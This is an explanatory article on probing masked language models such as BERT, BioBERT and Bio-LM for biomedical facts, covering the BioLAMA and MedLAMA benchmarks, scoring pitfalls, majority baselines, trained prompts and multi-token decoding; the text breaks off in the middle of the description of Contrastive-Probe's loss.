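# Probing masked language models for biomedical facts and the bias toward frequently mentioned entities

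## How a language model is asked for a medical fact

A masked language model is a neural network that learns by filling in hidden words, using the text on both sides of each gap. The best-known example is BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018. Such a model trains on billions of words and may well pick up facts along with grammar. Since about 2019, researchers have tried to find out which facts a model has learned by giving it sentences with a blank, such as "Hepatitis has symptoms such as ___", a method they call probing.

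Experts spend years building databases of diseases, drugs and genes, and new papers appear faster than people can read them. *BioBERT* (Lee, Yoon et al., 2019) reports that more than 3,000 new peer-reviewed articles are published every day. If a doctor or database curator could query a model trained on all that text, much of this work would no longer be needed.

### Learning from hidden words

The training recipe comes from Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*. They took about 3.3 billion words of English Wikipedia and books, cut the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and picked 15% of the positions at random. They put a placeholder token at 80% of those positions, put a random token at 10%, and left the original token at the remaining 10%. The network had to predict the original token at every chosen position. They used this mixture because the placeholder never appears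 when people later adapt the model to other tasks, so a model that had only made predictions at placeholders would be badly prepared for ordinary text.

To make a prediction, the network gives every token a vector (768 numbers in the smaller BERT) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, where each one takes in information from all the others. Call the vector that comes out at the gap *h*. An output layer holds one row of weights *W* and one offset *b* for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

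P(token *i*) = exp(*W*ᵢ·*h* + *b*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*W*ⱼ·*h* + *b*ⱼ)

BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens. For every blank, the model gives each token a probability, and these probabilities add up to one. Sorting them from high to low gives the ranked list used in probing. During training, the penalty at each blank is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the original token, which is about 0.7 for a probability of 50% and 4.6 for 1%.

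The penalty shrinks when the model gives a higher probability to the word that appeared in the text, whether or not the sentence is true. When the surrounding words reveal little about the missing word, a common word is the safest guess.

Older language models mostly predicted the next word from the words before it, so they were poorly suited to filling a gap in the middle of a sentence. A masked model is trained to fill such gaps, so a probe gives it the same task with a sentence that the researcher wrote.

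### Why drug names come in pieces

A vocabulary of 30,000 entries cannot hold the name of every drug, gene and disease, so these models also use subwords, which are pieces of words. *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (Gu, Tinn and colleagues, 2020) describes how a program builds such a vocabulary. It starts from single characters, adds the most frequent pair of adjacent pieces in the text as a new piece, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a preset size. BERT's variant, WordPiece, chooses merges by a likelihood score instead of raw frequency. The resulting vocabulary keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones into pieces. Which words count as rare depends on the text used to build the vocabulary, which for BERT was Wikipedia and books.

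BioBERT, a biomedical model that kept BERT's vocabulary, splits the name of the breast cancer drug tamoxifen into "Tam", "ox", "ife" and "n", as Wysocki, Zhou and colleagues (2022) point out in *Transformers and the Representation of Biomedical Background Knowledge*. None of these fragments relates to cancer, and the model has to identify the drug from their sequence. Gu and colleagues found that BERT's vocabulary splits naloxone into four pieces, acetyltransferase into seven, and even hypertension into two. All three are whole words in the vocabulary they built from PubMed, the US index of biomedical abstracts.

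Each blank in a probing prompt holds one token. BERT can fill a single blank with "diabetes" or "insulin", but it needs four blanks to produce "naloxone", so the researcher must know or guess the length of the answer beforehand. The format therefore favours familiar names regardless of what the model knows. In MedLAMA, a medical question set that Meng, Liu and colleagues (2021) built in *Rewire-then-Probe*, only 2.6% of the answers were single tokens.

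### The models

Seven models appear repeatedly in this literature. They share a basic design and differ mainly in their training text and the source of their vocabulary.

- BERT learned from Wikipedia and books. The smaller version has 110 million parameters and the larger one 340 million.
- RoBERTa is BERT's design with a more thorough training run. *RoBERTa* (2019) describes its vocabulary of 50,000 pieces, and *The Diminishing Returns of Masked Language Models to Science* (2022) lists further changes, such as a fresh random choice of hidden tokens each time a passage comes round.
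- BioBERT starts from BERT's finished weights. Lee and colleagues continued the training on 4.5 billion words of PubMed abstracts and 13.5 billion words of full articles, and kept the old vocabulary so that the old weights would still fit.
- PubMedBERT is the model of Gu and colleagues, who trained it from scratch on PubMed text with a PubMed vocabulary. They reasoned that a field with thirty million abstracts of its own gains little from Wikipedia.
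- Bio-LM comes from Lewis, Ott and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Language Models for Biomedical and Clinical Tasks*. It combines RoBERTa's design with biomedical text and a 50,000-piece vocabulary learned from PubMed.
- ClinicalBERT continues BioBERT's training on MIMIC-III, a collection of de-identified notes from about 60,000 intensive care admissions. Alsentzer and colleagues made this one in 2019. Huang and colleagues published a different model under the same name that year.
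- BioMegatron is a larger biomedical model, and *BioMegatron* (2020) uses it to study the effects of size and vocabulary.

The choice of vocabulary seems to matter only a little on ordinary text-processing tasks. Lewis and colleagues found that a biomedical vocabulary gave a gain of 0.6 to 0.7 points in labeling words and mixed results in classifying passages. Probing is plausibly more sensitive to the choice of vocabulary, since the model has to build its answer from the vocabulary's pieces.

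### Facts as triples

To test a model on thousands of facts, researchers need the facts in a uniform format, usually a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (hepatitis, has symptom, abdominal pain). For each relation, someone writes a sentence template with a slot for the subject and a blank for the object. A program then uses the templates to turn every triple into a fill-in-the-blank question, called a cloze prompt.

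Medical triples come mostly from existing databases. The largest is the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which merges more than 150 vocabularies, including SNOMED CT, a standard terminology for clinical records. The 2021 release that Meng and colleagues used contains 3.6 million entities and 35.2 million triples. The Comparative Toxicogenomics Database (CTD) records how chemicals, genes and diseases affect one another, with some entries curated by people and others inferred automatically. Wikidata is a public database of general facts, including medical ones. *Can Language Models be Biomedical Knowledge Bases?* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) introduces BioLAMA, a set of 49,000 medical triples drawn from the CTD, the UMLS and Wikidata.

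Medical relations are seldom one-to-one. COVID-19, for example, causes headache, cough and fever, among other things. Sung and colleagues therefore merge all triples that share a subject and a relation into one question with a list of correct objects. These one-to-many relations complicate scoring.

### LAMA and the lower bound

The method comes from outside medicine. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced it with a test called LAMA. A model counted as knowing a fact if it could fill the blank in a sentence expressing that fact, such as "Dante was born in ___". Most of the questions covered 41 relations from Wikidata, with one handwritten template per relation. The rest were about births and deaths or common sense, apart from a few hundred reading-comprehension questions.

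The larger BERT ranked the right object first in 32.3% of the Wikidata questions. A conventional extraction system scored 33.8%, but its input was sentences already matched to the facts in question, and the researchers helped it match names to entities. The close result made the question in the paper's title a serious one. BERT's accuracy was 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as capital cities, but only 24.3% on relations where both sides can have several partners, as in most medical relations.

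Petroni and colleagues kept only facts whose answer is a single token. Longer answers would have required a search procedure with several adjustable settings, which would have obscured what they wanted to measure. They also had every model rank the same list of about 21,000 tokens. Both choices make sense for comparing models, but they leave out nearly all of medicine's proper names.

A wrong answer may reflect a badly worded template, since a different template for the same relation sometimes did better and sometimes worse. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), which introduced the LAMA benchmark, compares this to a database that stores a relation as "works-For" and returns nothing for the query "is-working-for", even though the fact is there. The LAMA score is therefore a lower bound on what the model knows. According to *How to Query Language Models?* (2021), Jiang and colleagues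 later raised BERT models' LAMA scores significantly by using a more varied set of prompts.

The argument covers only one kind of error, because a good guess also counts as a success. Petroni and colleagues warn that BERT may have learned which objects tend to appear near which subjects without "understanding" any sentence that states the fact. Kalo and Fichtel's *KAMEL*, a later test built partly in response, cites studies that attribute good LAMA results to educated guesses or recall of the training text. A LAMA score therefore misses facts that the prompt failed to bring out and includes some correct answers that reflect no knowledge of the subject. It is a lower bound on what the model knows only if every correct answer counts as knowledge.

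### One question from start to finish

LAMA's common-sense portion contains the triple (virus, causes, infection), with the prompt "Sometimes virus causes ___". Petroni and colleagues list the five tokens that the larger BERT ranked highest, with the log probability of each. The last column gives the corresponding probabilities, assuming natural logarithms.

| Rank | Answer | Log probability | Probability |
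|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disease | −1.2 | 30% |
| 2 | cancer | −2.0 | 14% |
| 3 | infection | −2.6 | 7% |
| 4 | plague | −3.3 | 4% |
| 5 | fever | −3.4 | 3% |

The usual score is Acc@k, the share of questions for which at least one of the model's top *k* answers is on the list of correct objects. Here the list contains only "infection". The model ranks "disease" first and "infection" third, so the question counts as a failure for Acc@1 and a success for Acc@5. If the database had also listed "disease", which is a defensible answer, the same answers would have counted as a success for both.

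The length of the list matters more in medicine. Sung and colleagues report that, for pulmonary tuberculosis and a prompt of the form "has symptoms such as", Bio-LM's top five answers were hemoptysis, haemoptysis, dyspnea, cough and chest pain. A doctor would accept all of them, though the first two are spellings of the same word, which means coughing up blood. If "cough" were the only answer listed as correct, Acc@1 would record a failure and Acc@5 a success. Sung and colleagues therefore report both figures.

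LAMA's measure, precision at *k*, handles multiple correct answers differently from Acc@k. It tests one target object at a time and first removes the other known correct objects from the ranking. If the target were "cough" and the database also listed the other four answers, "cough" would move up to first place. A disease with five listed symptoms therefore counts as five tests, but as one under Acc@k. Scores from the two measures are not interchangeable, even when both are called accuracy.

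A model may get some of these questions right without using the subject. On LAMA's Wikidata questions, a baseline that ignored the subject and always ranked the relation's most frequent object first scored 22.0%, against BERT's 32.3%. Similarly, a model could answer many symptom questions correctly by learning that the answer tends to be "pain" or "fever". When researchers measure this tendency to favor certain answers by hiding the subject, they call it prompt bias.

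Petroni and colleagues found that BERT was better at recalling facts when the object appeared more often in its training text, while the number of times the subject appeared made no such difference. This is especially worrying for medicine. Wysocki and colleagues, writing about cancer treatment, see little value in a model's accuracy on well-known relations, because specialists already know those. A model would be more useful for obscure relations, but the training text covers those least.

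## Building a set of biomedical questions

How much a probe can reveal about obscure medical relations depends first on which facts it includes. The two main sets were built independently in 2021, BioLAMA by Sung and colleagues and MedLAMA by Meng and colleagues. They share one relation (which drug may treat which disease) and no questions.

### Choosing the facts

The UMLS release behind BioLAMA has 974 relations, far more than a test needs, so Sung and colleagues had domain experts pick the 16 most important. They took only human-curated triples from the CTD, because an automatically inferred triple may be false, and a model would then be penalized for a correct answer.

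They also dropped relations with fewer than 500 triples. Most of these were too complicated or of little use, such as which chemicals affect the methylation of a gene. Small relations also give noisy scores. Half of the triples go into the test, so a relation with 500 triples has only 250 test questions, and a true accuracy of 5% can easily come out as 3% or 7%. They capped each relation at 2,000 triples, which keeps a few huge relations from filling the set.

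| Source | Relations | Triples | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTD | 15 | 22,017 | Dieldrin results in increased activity of ___ protein |
| UMLS | 16 | 21,164 | Braxy is caused by ___ |
| Wikidata | 5 | 5,855 | The standard treatment for patients with influenza is a drug such as ___ |

BioLAMA contains 49,036 triples in 36 relations. Some of its questions go well beyond everyday medicine, such as those involving braxy, a disease of sheep. The headline BioLAMA score averages the three sources equally, so Wikidata's five relations determine a third of the score with 12% of the triples.

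Sung and colleagues split the questions for each relation 40:10:50 into sets for training prompts, choosing between prompts, and testing. A prompt tuned on the test questions would score well on them but might do poorly on others.

Meng and colleagues used only UMLS. They reviewed its relations by hand in several rounds and removed those that matter only to the organisation of the database, such as links that file one term under another. They then drew 1,000 questions at random for each of the 19 remaining relations, so every relation has the same weight.

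### Names a model could write

BioLAMA's answers average 4.52 subwords, compared with one in LAMA. Sung and colleagues excluded entities whose names have more than ten subwords, which still kept 90% of entities. Their decoding procedure fills at most ten blanks, so no model could produce a longer name, even if it had learned the fact. They counted subwords with BERT's vocabulary, though, so the cap probably excludes some names that a model with a PubMed vocabulary could have written in ten or fewer.

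Some short names in UMLS are still hard to read because they are codes inherited from its source vocabularies. For example, t(8;21)(q22;q22) stands for an exchange of material between chromosomes 8 and 21. A model whose vocabulary was built for ordinary words splits such a string into fragments, so a wrong answer might reflect the notation rather than a gap in knowledge. Meng and colleagues removed these names by hand. Blood specialists use this code in their papers, so the filter also excludes some real medical terms.

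### Questions that contain their answers

MedLAMA's source data includes a triple stating that "Dengue virus live antigen CYD serotype 1" may prevent dengue. A model can correctly answer a question built from this triple by copying the word "dengue" from the question.

Researchers first noticed this problem in LAMA. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, deleted every question whose answer appears inside the subject's name, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___". This removed 12% of the questions, and 81% of those about manufacturers. The smaller BERT's score fell from 29.2% to 22.3%. A variant of BERT that received a single vector for the subject, instead of its spelled-out name, scored 29.1% before the deletion and 29.2% after, which suggests that the deleted questions were not just easier in general.

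Sung and colleagues applied the same filter to BioLAMA, which removed pairs such as "iron deficiency" and "iron". Meng and colleagues kept the easy questions but defined a "hard" subset that excludes them by two rules. The first rule removes a question if more than a tenth of its correct answers appear word for word in the question. No question has more than ten answers, so one such answer is enough unless the list has exactly ten. The second rule is meant to catch partial overlaps, such as magnesium chloride preventing magnesium deficiency. It removes anything with a ROUGE-L score above 0.1, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts have in common. On the hard subset, BERT lost about two thirds of its Acc@1 and PubMedBERT about a fifth, so the general model seems to have relied more on repeated words.

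BioLAMA's filter is weaker because it removes a question only if the subject contains the whole answer. It keeps the question about DICER1 syndrome because "DICER1 syndrome" doesn't contain the full answer, "DICER1 gene", which was Bio-LM's first answer. For the disease GM1 gangliosidosis, Bio-LM's first answer was "GM1 gene", but GM1 is a fatty molecule and the gene responsible is GLB1. Bio-LM's second-best UMLS relation was the one between diseases and their genes, and I expect some of that success comes from building gene names out of disease names.

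A name can also hint at the answer without sharing any words with it. BERT tended to guess that people with Italian-sounding names spoke Italian, so Poerner and colleagues asked it which language, city or country each name suggested and deleted the questions where this gave the answer away. BERT's score fell further, to 20.2%. Neither medical set has a filter like this, although drug names often contain hints. Names ending in "-pril" belong to one family of blood pressure drugs, so a model could answer MedLAMA's question about moexipril from knowledge of the family, without having learned anything about moexipril in particular.

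### Hundreds of correct answers

Diseases usually disturb the body in several ways, but the body can show this in only a limited number of ways. A disease therefore has many symptoms, each shared with many other diseases. Similarly, most drugs have several uses, and many genes play a part in several diseases. *Insights into Analogy Completion from the Biomedical Domain* (Newman-Griffis, Lai and Fosler-Lussier, 2017) reports that most relationships in the UMLS are many-to-many.

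The lists can be very long. *Context Variance Evaluation of Pretrained Language Models for Prompt-based Biomedical Knowledge Probing* (Yao, Cao and colleagues, 2022) reports that the UMLS lists 474 symptoms for asthma and at least 66 diseases related to cough. Doctors work with much shorter lists. For *DSR* (Zlabinger, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2020), physicians compiled the symptoms of 20 diseases from textbooks and a medical website, and listed 13 for asthma. Diseases in BIOS, another medical database, have about 14 symptoms on average, according to *Extracting Biomedical Factual Knowledge Using Pretrained Language Model and Electronic Health Record* (Yao, Cao and colleagues, 2022).

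Long lists of correct answers can raise or lower scores, depending on the scoring rule. If each symptom of asthma is a separate question, and the model succeeds when that symptom is in its top five answers, a model that ranked all 474 symptoms above every wrong answer would still fail on 469 of them and score about 1%. Removing the other correct answers from the ranking, as Petroni and colleagues did, solves this problem if the list is complete.

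Merging the symptoms into one question, as BioLAMA does, makes the question too easy. Acc@k counts a question as correct if any of the model's top k answers is acceptable, so when there are 474 acceptable answers, nearly any symptom counts. A model that answered "cough" for every lung disease would score well without knowing much about any of them.

Meng and colleagues limited each question to ten correct answers, and the average is 2.3. This limit keeps lucky guesses rare. But leaving out every subject with more than ten answers would remove asthma and many other common diseases, while shortening their answer lists would mean marking some correct answers wrong.

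Mean average precision would help here. Newman-Griffis and colleagues recommend it in their work testing word vectors on medical analogies. At each correct answer in the ranking, it calculates the share of answers so far that are correct, then averages these shares. If a disease has two listed symptoms and the model ranks them first and fourth, the result is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. Acc@1 would give a perfect score even if the second symptom ranked thousandth. Neither BioLAMA nor MedLAMA reports mean average precision.

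Later question sets mostly avoid the problem by choosing other facts. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) allows one correct answer per question and gives the model a fixed set of options to rank. It discards about two thirds of the 234 general-knowledge relations it started with, including those where Wikidata's lists of objects are often incomplete. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) builds on *BEAR*. Under *BEAR*'s rules, a medical set would lose symptoms and most treatments, which are the facts people most want to ask about.

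Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fact or Guesswork?*, turn UMLS triples into statements for the model to judge true or false. To make a false statement, they swap the object for a random one of the same type, then check that the new triple is not in their collection. Fewer than 1% of the new triples were in it. The check can't catch a new triple that is true but hasn't been recorded.

### Correct answers missing from the list

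Medical databases are incomplete, so a model that correctly gives a fact missing from the database is marked wrong. *Semantic Deep Learning* points out that SNOMED CT, for example, doesn't state which treatments suit a disease, such as inhaled steroids for asthma. The UMLS has to get its treatment facts from other vocabularies. Even the basic hierarchy of SNOMED CT is incomplete. In *Leveraging logical definitions and lexical features to detect missing IS-A relations*, experts confirmed 118 of 150 suspected missing links, but a program had selected those 150, so the figure is weak evidence of how common such gaps are.

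Differences in wording cause similar errors. Zlabinger and colleagues found that programs for extracting symptoms lost marks for answering "acute abdomen" for appendicitis, because the physicians' list had "abdominal pain". Different wordings of the same answer can also take up more than one place in a model's ranking. In the demonstration in dmis-lab's *BioLAMA*, the public release of the data and code, Bio-LM's top ten symptoms of liver cancer include both "jaundice and ascites" and "ascites and jaundice".

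Meng and colleagues tried to measure how many correct answers their scoring missed. They asked a PhD graduate in cell biology to rate PubMedBERT's top ten answers to each of 15 questions from 1 to 5. Of the 150 answers, 13 (8.7%) were correct according to the UMLS lists and 33 (22%) according to the expert's ratings, because the expert rated 20 answers that the UMLS lacked as 5. The expert also gave three UMLS answers a 3, which means related to the question but not correct.

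The paper labels both percentages acc@10, but they are shares of answers, not questions, so they cannot be compared with the model's scores on the full benchmark. Even a perfect model would not get near 100% on this measure. If the 15 questions had the usual 2.3 listed answers each, only about 35 of the 150 answers could have matched the lists.

I think the check shows that UMLS lists leave out correct answers, since a few clear cases are enough for that, but it can't show how many. Answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so the effective sample size is closer to 15 than to 150. Some of the ratings also look generous. One question asks for findings in refractory monomorphic post-transplant lymphoproliferative disorder, a rare disease that can follow a transplant. The expert accepted seven answers, but six were names for this disease or its close relatives, including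 the name in the question. For the gene that encodes the protein tuberin, the expert accepted "Tuberin" as well as the correct TSC2. Without those six names and "Tuberin", the count would be 26 of 150, or 17%, which is still twice the UMLS figure.

A second assessor would have shown how much depends on personal judgment. When three physicians marked the leading symptoms in Zlabinger and colleagues' lists, one chose 2.1 per disease on average and another 3.8. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61 overall but 0.21 for depression.

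Correct answers also get marked wrong outside medicine. *SimKGC* (2022) describes a program that predicts missing facts in Wikidata. Human annotators reviewed a sample of its answers that had been scored as wrong, and judged 24% correct when the program had to supply the object and 74% when it had to supply the subject. In MedLAMA's check the equivalent share was 20 of 137, about 15%. Scores based on incomplete answer lists are probably too low, but nobody has the data to say by how much for a given medical relation, so multiplying a benchmark score by 33/13 would be a mistake.

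### What a single repeated answer would score

Some answers are correct for many questions. In Zlabinger and colleagues' collection, fatigue is a symptom of 15 of the 20 diseases, so a program that always answered "fatigue" would have an Acc@1 of 75%. A model's score is evidence that it can tell diseases apart only if it beats this majority baseline.

The baseline can be high by accident. Wiland and colleagues point out that in LAMA's relation for which continent a place is on, the answer is Antarctica for 72% of the places. Wikidata has entries for many small Antarctic islands, and random sampling picked them up.

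Sung and colleagues reduced this effect in BioLAMA by cutting back the most frequent objects in each relation until they were no more common than the fifth most frequent. Averaged over relations, the most common object still accounts for 11.13% of the CTD questions, 9.67% of the UMLS questions and 5.76% of the Wikidata questions. Bio-LM's best Acc@1 on UMLS, 8.25%, is therefore lower than the score from always answering with each relation's most common object. On Wikidata, its score is about twice that baseline.

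The published majority shares are a baseline only for Acc@1. After the most common objects were cut back, the top five objects in a relation should be about equally common, so a program that always listed those five could have an Acc@5 several times higher than the majority share. Sung and colleagues do not report that figure, which makes their Acc@5 scores hard to judge.

The baseline for the true/false format is much higher. Li and colleagues made three false statements for every true one, so answering "false" every time scores 75%. The Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3 families and Ministral-8B averaged between 59% and 71%.

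Comparing a model that gets only a handwritten prompt with the majority baseline is a little unfair. The baseline uses the most common answer in the database, information the model has no access to, so a model could encode a fair number of facts and still score lower. Prompts trained on BioLAMA's 40% training portion have the opposite problem, because they can pick up the common answers during training. Meng and colleagues avoided trained prompts for this reason.

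## Writing the prompt and reading out a long answer

Once the triples are ready, a researcher still has to choose how to word each prompt and how to convert the model's probabilities into a name. Both choices can change the score a great deal, even for the same model.

### Prompts written by hand

Sung and colleagues wrote several templates for each BioLAMA relation with help from domain experts, then kept the one that scored best on the development questions. Even these manual prompts therefore depend on the development answers, though choosing among a few templates can add very little information about those answers to the prompt.

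The template with the best score does not always express the relation. For the relation between a disease and the drugs that may treat it, the template asks for "the most widely used drug for preventing" the disease. Two other relations, one about prevention and one about treatment, both use a template in which the drug "treats" the disease. For a given drug, a model must rank the diseases identically for both relations, so the test cannot show whether it distinguishes prevention from treatment.

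The position of the blank may also matter. Of the three UMLS templates that start with the blank, two, such as "___ is finding of disease" followed by the disease's name, had 740 test questions, and Bio-LM with manual prompts had no correct answer in its top five for any of them. On the third, in which the blank "causes" the disease, its Acc@5 was 7.32%. This evidence is weak, because Bio-LM also scored zero on two UMLS relations whose templates end with the blank.

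A template can also be so loose that a useless answer fits. MedLAMA's template for the findings of a disease is just "[disease] may have ___". Meng and colleagues tried it on a rare disorder that follows transplants. BlueBERT, a version of BERT further trained on PubMed, predicted "manifestations" and "relapses".

### OptiPrompt

Since a model turns every token into a vector first, a prompt's vectors need not match real words. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, used this freedom in a method called OptiPrompt. In its simplest form, a prompt is the subject's name, then *m* free vectors, then the blank. The model's own weights stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts only the free vectors to minimize

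L = −(1/|D|) Σ₍ₛ,ₒ₎ log P(blank = *o* | *s*, *v*₁, …, *v*ₘ)

Here D is the set of training pairs for one relation, and the sum runs over each pair of subject *s* and object *o* in D. The loss is the same as in BERT's original training, but training updates only the prompt, and each relation has one prompt. The best version starts from the vectors of the words in the manual template and keeps their positions.

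On LAMA, OptiPrompt raised the smaller BERT's Acc@1 from 31.1% with manual prompts to 48.6%. The best earlier method, AutoPrompt, scored 42.2%. AutoPrompt searches for a good sequence of real tokens, and the result can be gibberish. For example, its prompt for citizenship contains the words "badminton pieces internationally representing". Manual prompts did better than OptiPrompt only on the two relations about capital cities, scoring 68.0% against 59.6%.

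Sung and colleagues adapted OptiPrompt to multi-token answers. They trained each prompt on 206 to 772 questions and averaged the scores of five runs. The template "has symptoms such as" becomes at least four vectors of 768 numbers each. They fitted these numbers, at least 3,072 in total, to 672 questions, so the prompt has plenty of capacity to store information about the answers themselves.

### What a trained prompt picks up

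A trained prompt may carry some answers even when the training and test facts do not overlap, because the training facts contain patterns that help predict the test answers. Zhong and colleagues showed this with two simple classifiers fitted to the training triples, without any language model. One always gave the relation's most common answer and scored 17.3% on LAMA. The other also used the words in the subject's name and scored 24.6%. It had learned, for example, that anything with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA.

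They then trained prompts for a copy of BERT with random weights, which holds no facts. OptiPrompt still got some questions right, mostly by finding a prompt that triggers the most common answer. AutoPrompt got none right. With the pretrained BERT, though, AutoPrompt's prompts for six relations produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time, and one gave "bishop" as the position held by every person in the test.

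To estimate how much of the improvement came from such patterns, they called a LAMA question easy if either the word-counting classifier or a BERT with randomized weights or input vectors could answer it after training on the triples, and hard otherwise.

| Prompt | All questions | Easy (10,546) | Hard (23,493) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 31.1% | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2% | 68.2% | 26.7% |
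| OptiPrompt | 48.6% | 75.6% | 33.0% |

OptiPrompt gained 34 points over manual prompts on the easy questions and 9 on the hard ones. On a rough count, nearly two thirds of its extra correct answers were to questions that need no pretrained knowledge. The gain on the hard questions is better evidence that trained prompts also retrieve facts that manual prompts miss. Zhong and colleagues warn that the training data may allow guesses their classifiers did not find, even on the hard questions. Two years later, the survey *Give Me the Facts!* (2023) still called it unclear whether optimized prompts leak new knowledge into the model.

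Manual prompts have their own biases. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) found that a model's answers often depend more on the prompt than on the subject, for all three kinds of prompt the paper used. Training can strengthen this tendency.

Sung and colleagues report no control with random weights, and their results show why one would help. Training the prompt raised Bio-LM's Acc@1 from 0% to 8.42% on the relation between a chemical and the protein it makes more active. Yet Bio-LM's top answer was the estrogen receptor ESR1 for all four chemicals in their examples.

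### Filling several blanks

When a name needs several blanks, the model has to predict each token while the others may still be missing. Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) compared three ways of predicting these tokens in *X-FACTR*, a test of general facts in 23 languages.

An example is the prompt "Hepatitis has symptoms such as ___ ___", with made-up probabilities. While both blanks are empty, the model gives "dark" 30%, "abdominal" 25% and "joint" 20% for the first blank, and "pain" 50% and "urine" 28% for the second.

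- Independent decoding takes the top token at each blank. The result is "dark pain", which is not a symptom of anything.
- Left-to-right decoding fills the first blank with "dark" and then asks the model again. With "dark" in place, "urine" rises to 90%. The answer is "dark urine", with a probability of 0.30 × 0.90 = 27%.
- Confidence-based decoding starts where the model is surest, so it fills the second blank with "pain". The model then gives "abdominal" 50% for the first blank. The answer is "abdominal pain", with a probability of 0.50 × 0.50 = 25%.

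The last two answers are both real symptoms of hepatitis. Beam search, which keeps several partial answers at once, would find both. A program can also predict each token of a finished answer again, repeating this until nothing changes.

The correct length of the answer isn't known in advance, so the program tries one blank, then two, and so on up to a limit, and keeps the answer with the highest total log probability. This favours short answers. If the model gave "fatigue" a probability of 35% when there was only one blank, "fatigue" would beat "dark urine". Dividing the total by the number of tokens would reverse the order, with "dark urine" scoring −0.65 and "fatigue" −1.05. But in Jiang and colleagues' English test, this division lowered accuracy from 13.72% to 8.60%.

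Their multilingual BERT did much worse on long answers. With independent decoding, it answered 22.40% of the English questions correctly when the answer was a single token, but only 5.57% when the answer was longer. The best method for long answers about doubled the latter figure to 11.06%, but accuracy on single-token answers dropped to 9.29% because the model now chose long phrases where a short answer was correct. For the language Enrique Iglesias used to communicate in, the model answered "Spanish" with independent decoding and "his own words" with the other method. When the researchers gave the model the correct number of blanks, accuracy rose by 75% on average across languages, so much of the difficulty lies in choosing the length.

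Sung and colleagues used confidence-based decoding with up to ten blanks and a beam size of five. They set no list of permitted answers, because they wanted to see what the models produce unaided. Some of the results are not names. For example, Bio-LM's top five answers for which diseases a substance called SH-6 prevents included "Liver", "Malignant" and "Inf".

### Choosing from a list of names

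A program can avoid such fragments by scoring only real names. Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021), in *Multilingual LAMA*, took all the objects that occur in a relation as the candidates. For a name of *l* tokens, they put *l* blanks in the prompt and averaged the log probabilities of the name's tokens:

score(*e*) = (1/*l*) Σᵢ log P(blank *i* = *e*ᵢ)

In the hepatitis example, "abdominal pain" scores (log 0.25 + log 0.50)/2 = −1.04, followed by "fatigue" at −1.05, "joint pain" at −1.15 and "dark urine" at −1.24. "Dark pain" would score highest, at −0.95, but it isn't on the list.

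Kassner and colleagues tested multilingual BERT in 53 languages. On answers longer than one token, its average accuracy was 17% with a list of candidate answers and 3% without one. The list itself accounts for part of the accuracy, since it limits answers to the right type and rules out nearly all wrong ones. Meng and colleagues found that scores fall drastically when the list covers all the entities in the benchmark instead of only those for one relation.

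BEAR, the general-knowledge test with a fixed set of options, also scores complete candidates by computing the likelihood of each whole statement. The same test therefore works for masked models and models that generate text, as *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* explains.

### Scores on BioLAMA

Sung and colleagues compared the models with BEST, a search tool that looks up entities in an index of PubMed. For each question, they gave BEST a keyword query combining the subject and the relation's name, such as "(meclozine) AND (medical condition treat)". The table gives Acc@1 / Acc@5 in percent.

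| Method | CTD | UMLS | Wikidata | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEST search tool | 5.06 / 12.15 | 3.53 / 6.99 | 7.03 / 15.55 | 5.21 / 11.56 |
| BioBERT, manual prompts | 0.42 / 3.25 | 1.16 / 3.82 | 3.67 / 11.20 | 1.75 / 6.09 |
| BioBERT, OptiPrompt | 4.82 / 9.74 | 5.08 / 13.28 | 4.21 / 12.91 | 4.70 / 11.98 |
| Bio-LM, manual prompts | 1.77 / 7.30 | 3.44 / 8.88 | 11.97 / 25.92 | 5.72 / 14.03 |
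| Bio-LM, OptiPrompt | 2.99 / 10.19 | 8.25 / 20.19 | 10.60 / 25.15 | 7.28 / 18.51 |

Bio-LM scored highest of these language models, at 7.28 / 18.51, and is the only one with a vocabulary built from PubMed. General BERT reached 2.76 / 6.25 with OptiPrompt. Training the prompts helped Bio-LM most on UMLS and slightly hurt it on Wikidata. The majority baseline averages 8.85% Acc@1 across the three sources, which is higher than even the best language model.

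The comparison with BEST, the search tool, overstates the language models' advantage. BEST scored zero on ten relations, including all those that ask for a phenotype, probably because its index doesn't cover that kind of answer. On the two relations that ask for a drug given a disease, it beat Bio-LM with OptiPrompt: 20.52 / 42.24 against 8.79 / 22.76 in the UMLS relation, and 22.82 / 47.24 against 20.14 / 39.57 in the Wikidata one.

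Bio-LM's published scores for UMLS symptoms are 27.71 / 38.41 with both manual and trained prompts. This is probably a copying error, because the average of five training runs is very unlikely to match the manual prompt's score exactly. The error would matter because this is Bio-LM's best relation on BioLAMA, and so the example people are most likely to quote.

### Contrastive-Probe

MedLAMA came with a different way to read out answers. All the fill-in-the-blank methods need the model's output layer, which its developers may not release. PubMedBERT was released without its output layer, so nobody could test it this way. Meng and colleagues also argue that the output layer is a poor guide to what a model has learned, because people discard it when they adapt the model to other tasks.

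Their method, Contrastive-Probe, ignores the output layer and compares vectors. It first tunes the model briefly on ordinary sentences:

1. Draw 10,000 random sentences from PubMed (or from Wikipedia, for general BERT).
2. Cut off the second half of each sentence and put a single placeholder in its stead. "Social-distancing largely reduces coronavirus infections" becomes the query "Social-distancing largely ___", with the answer "reduces coronavirus infections".
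3. Run each query and each answer through the model, and represent each by the vector of the special token that opens every input.
4. Adjust the model's weights so that each query's vector moves closer to the vector of its own answer and away from the others in the same batch.

The loss for the last step, known as InfoNCE, is

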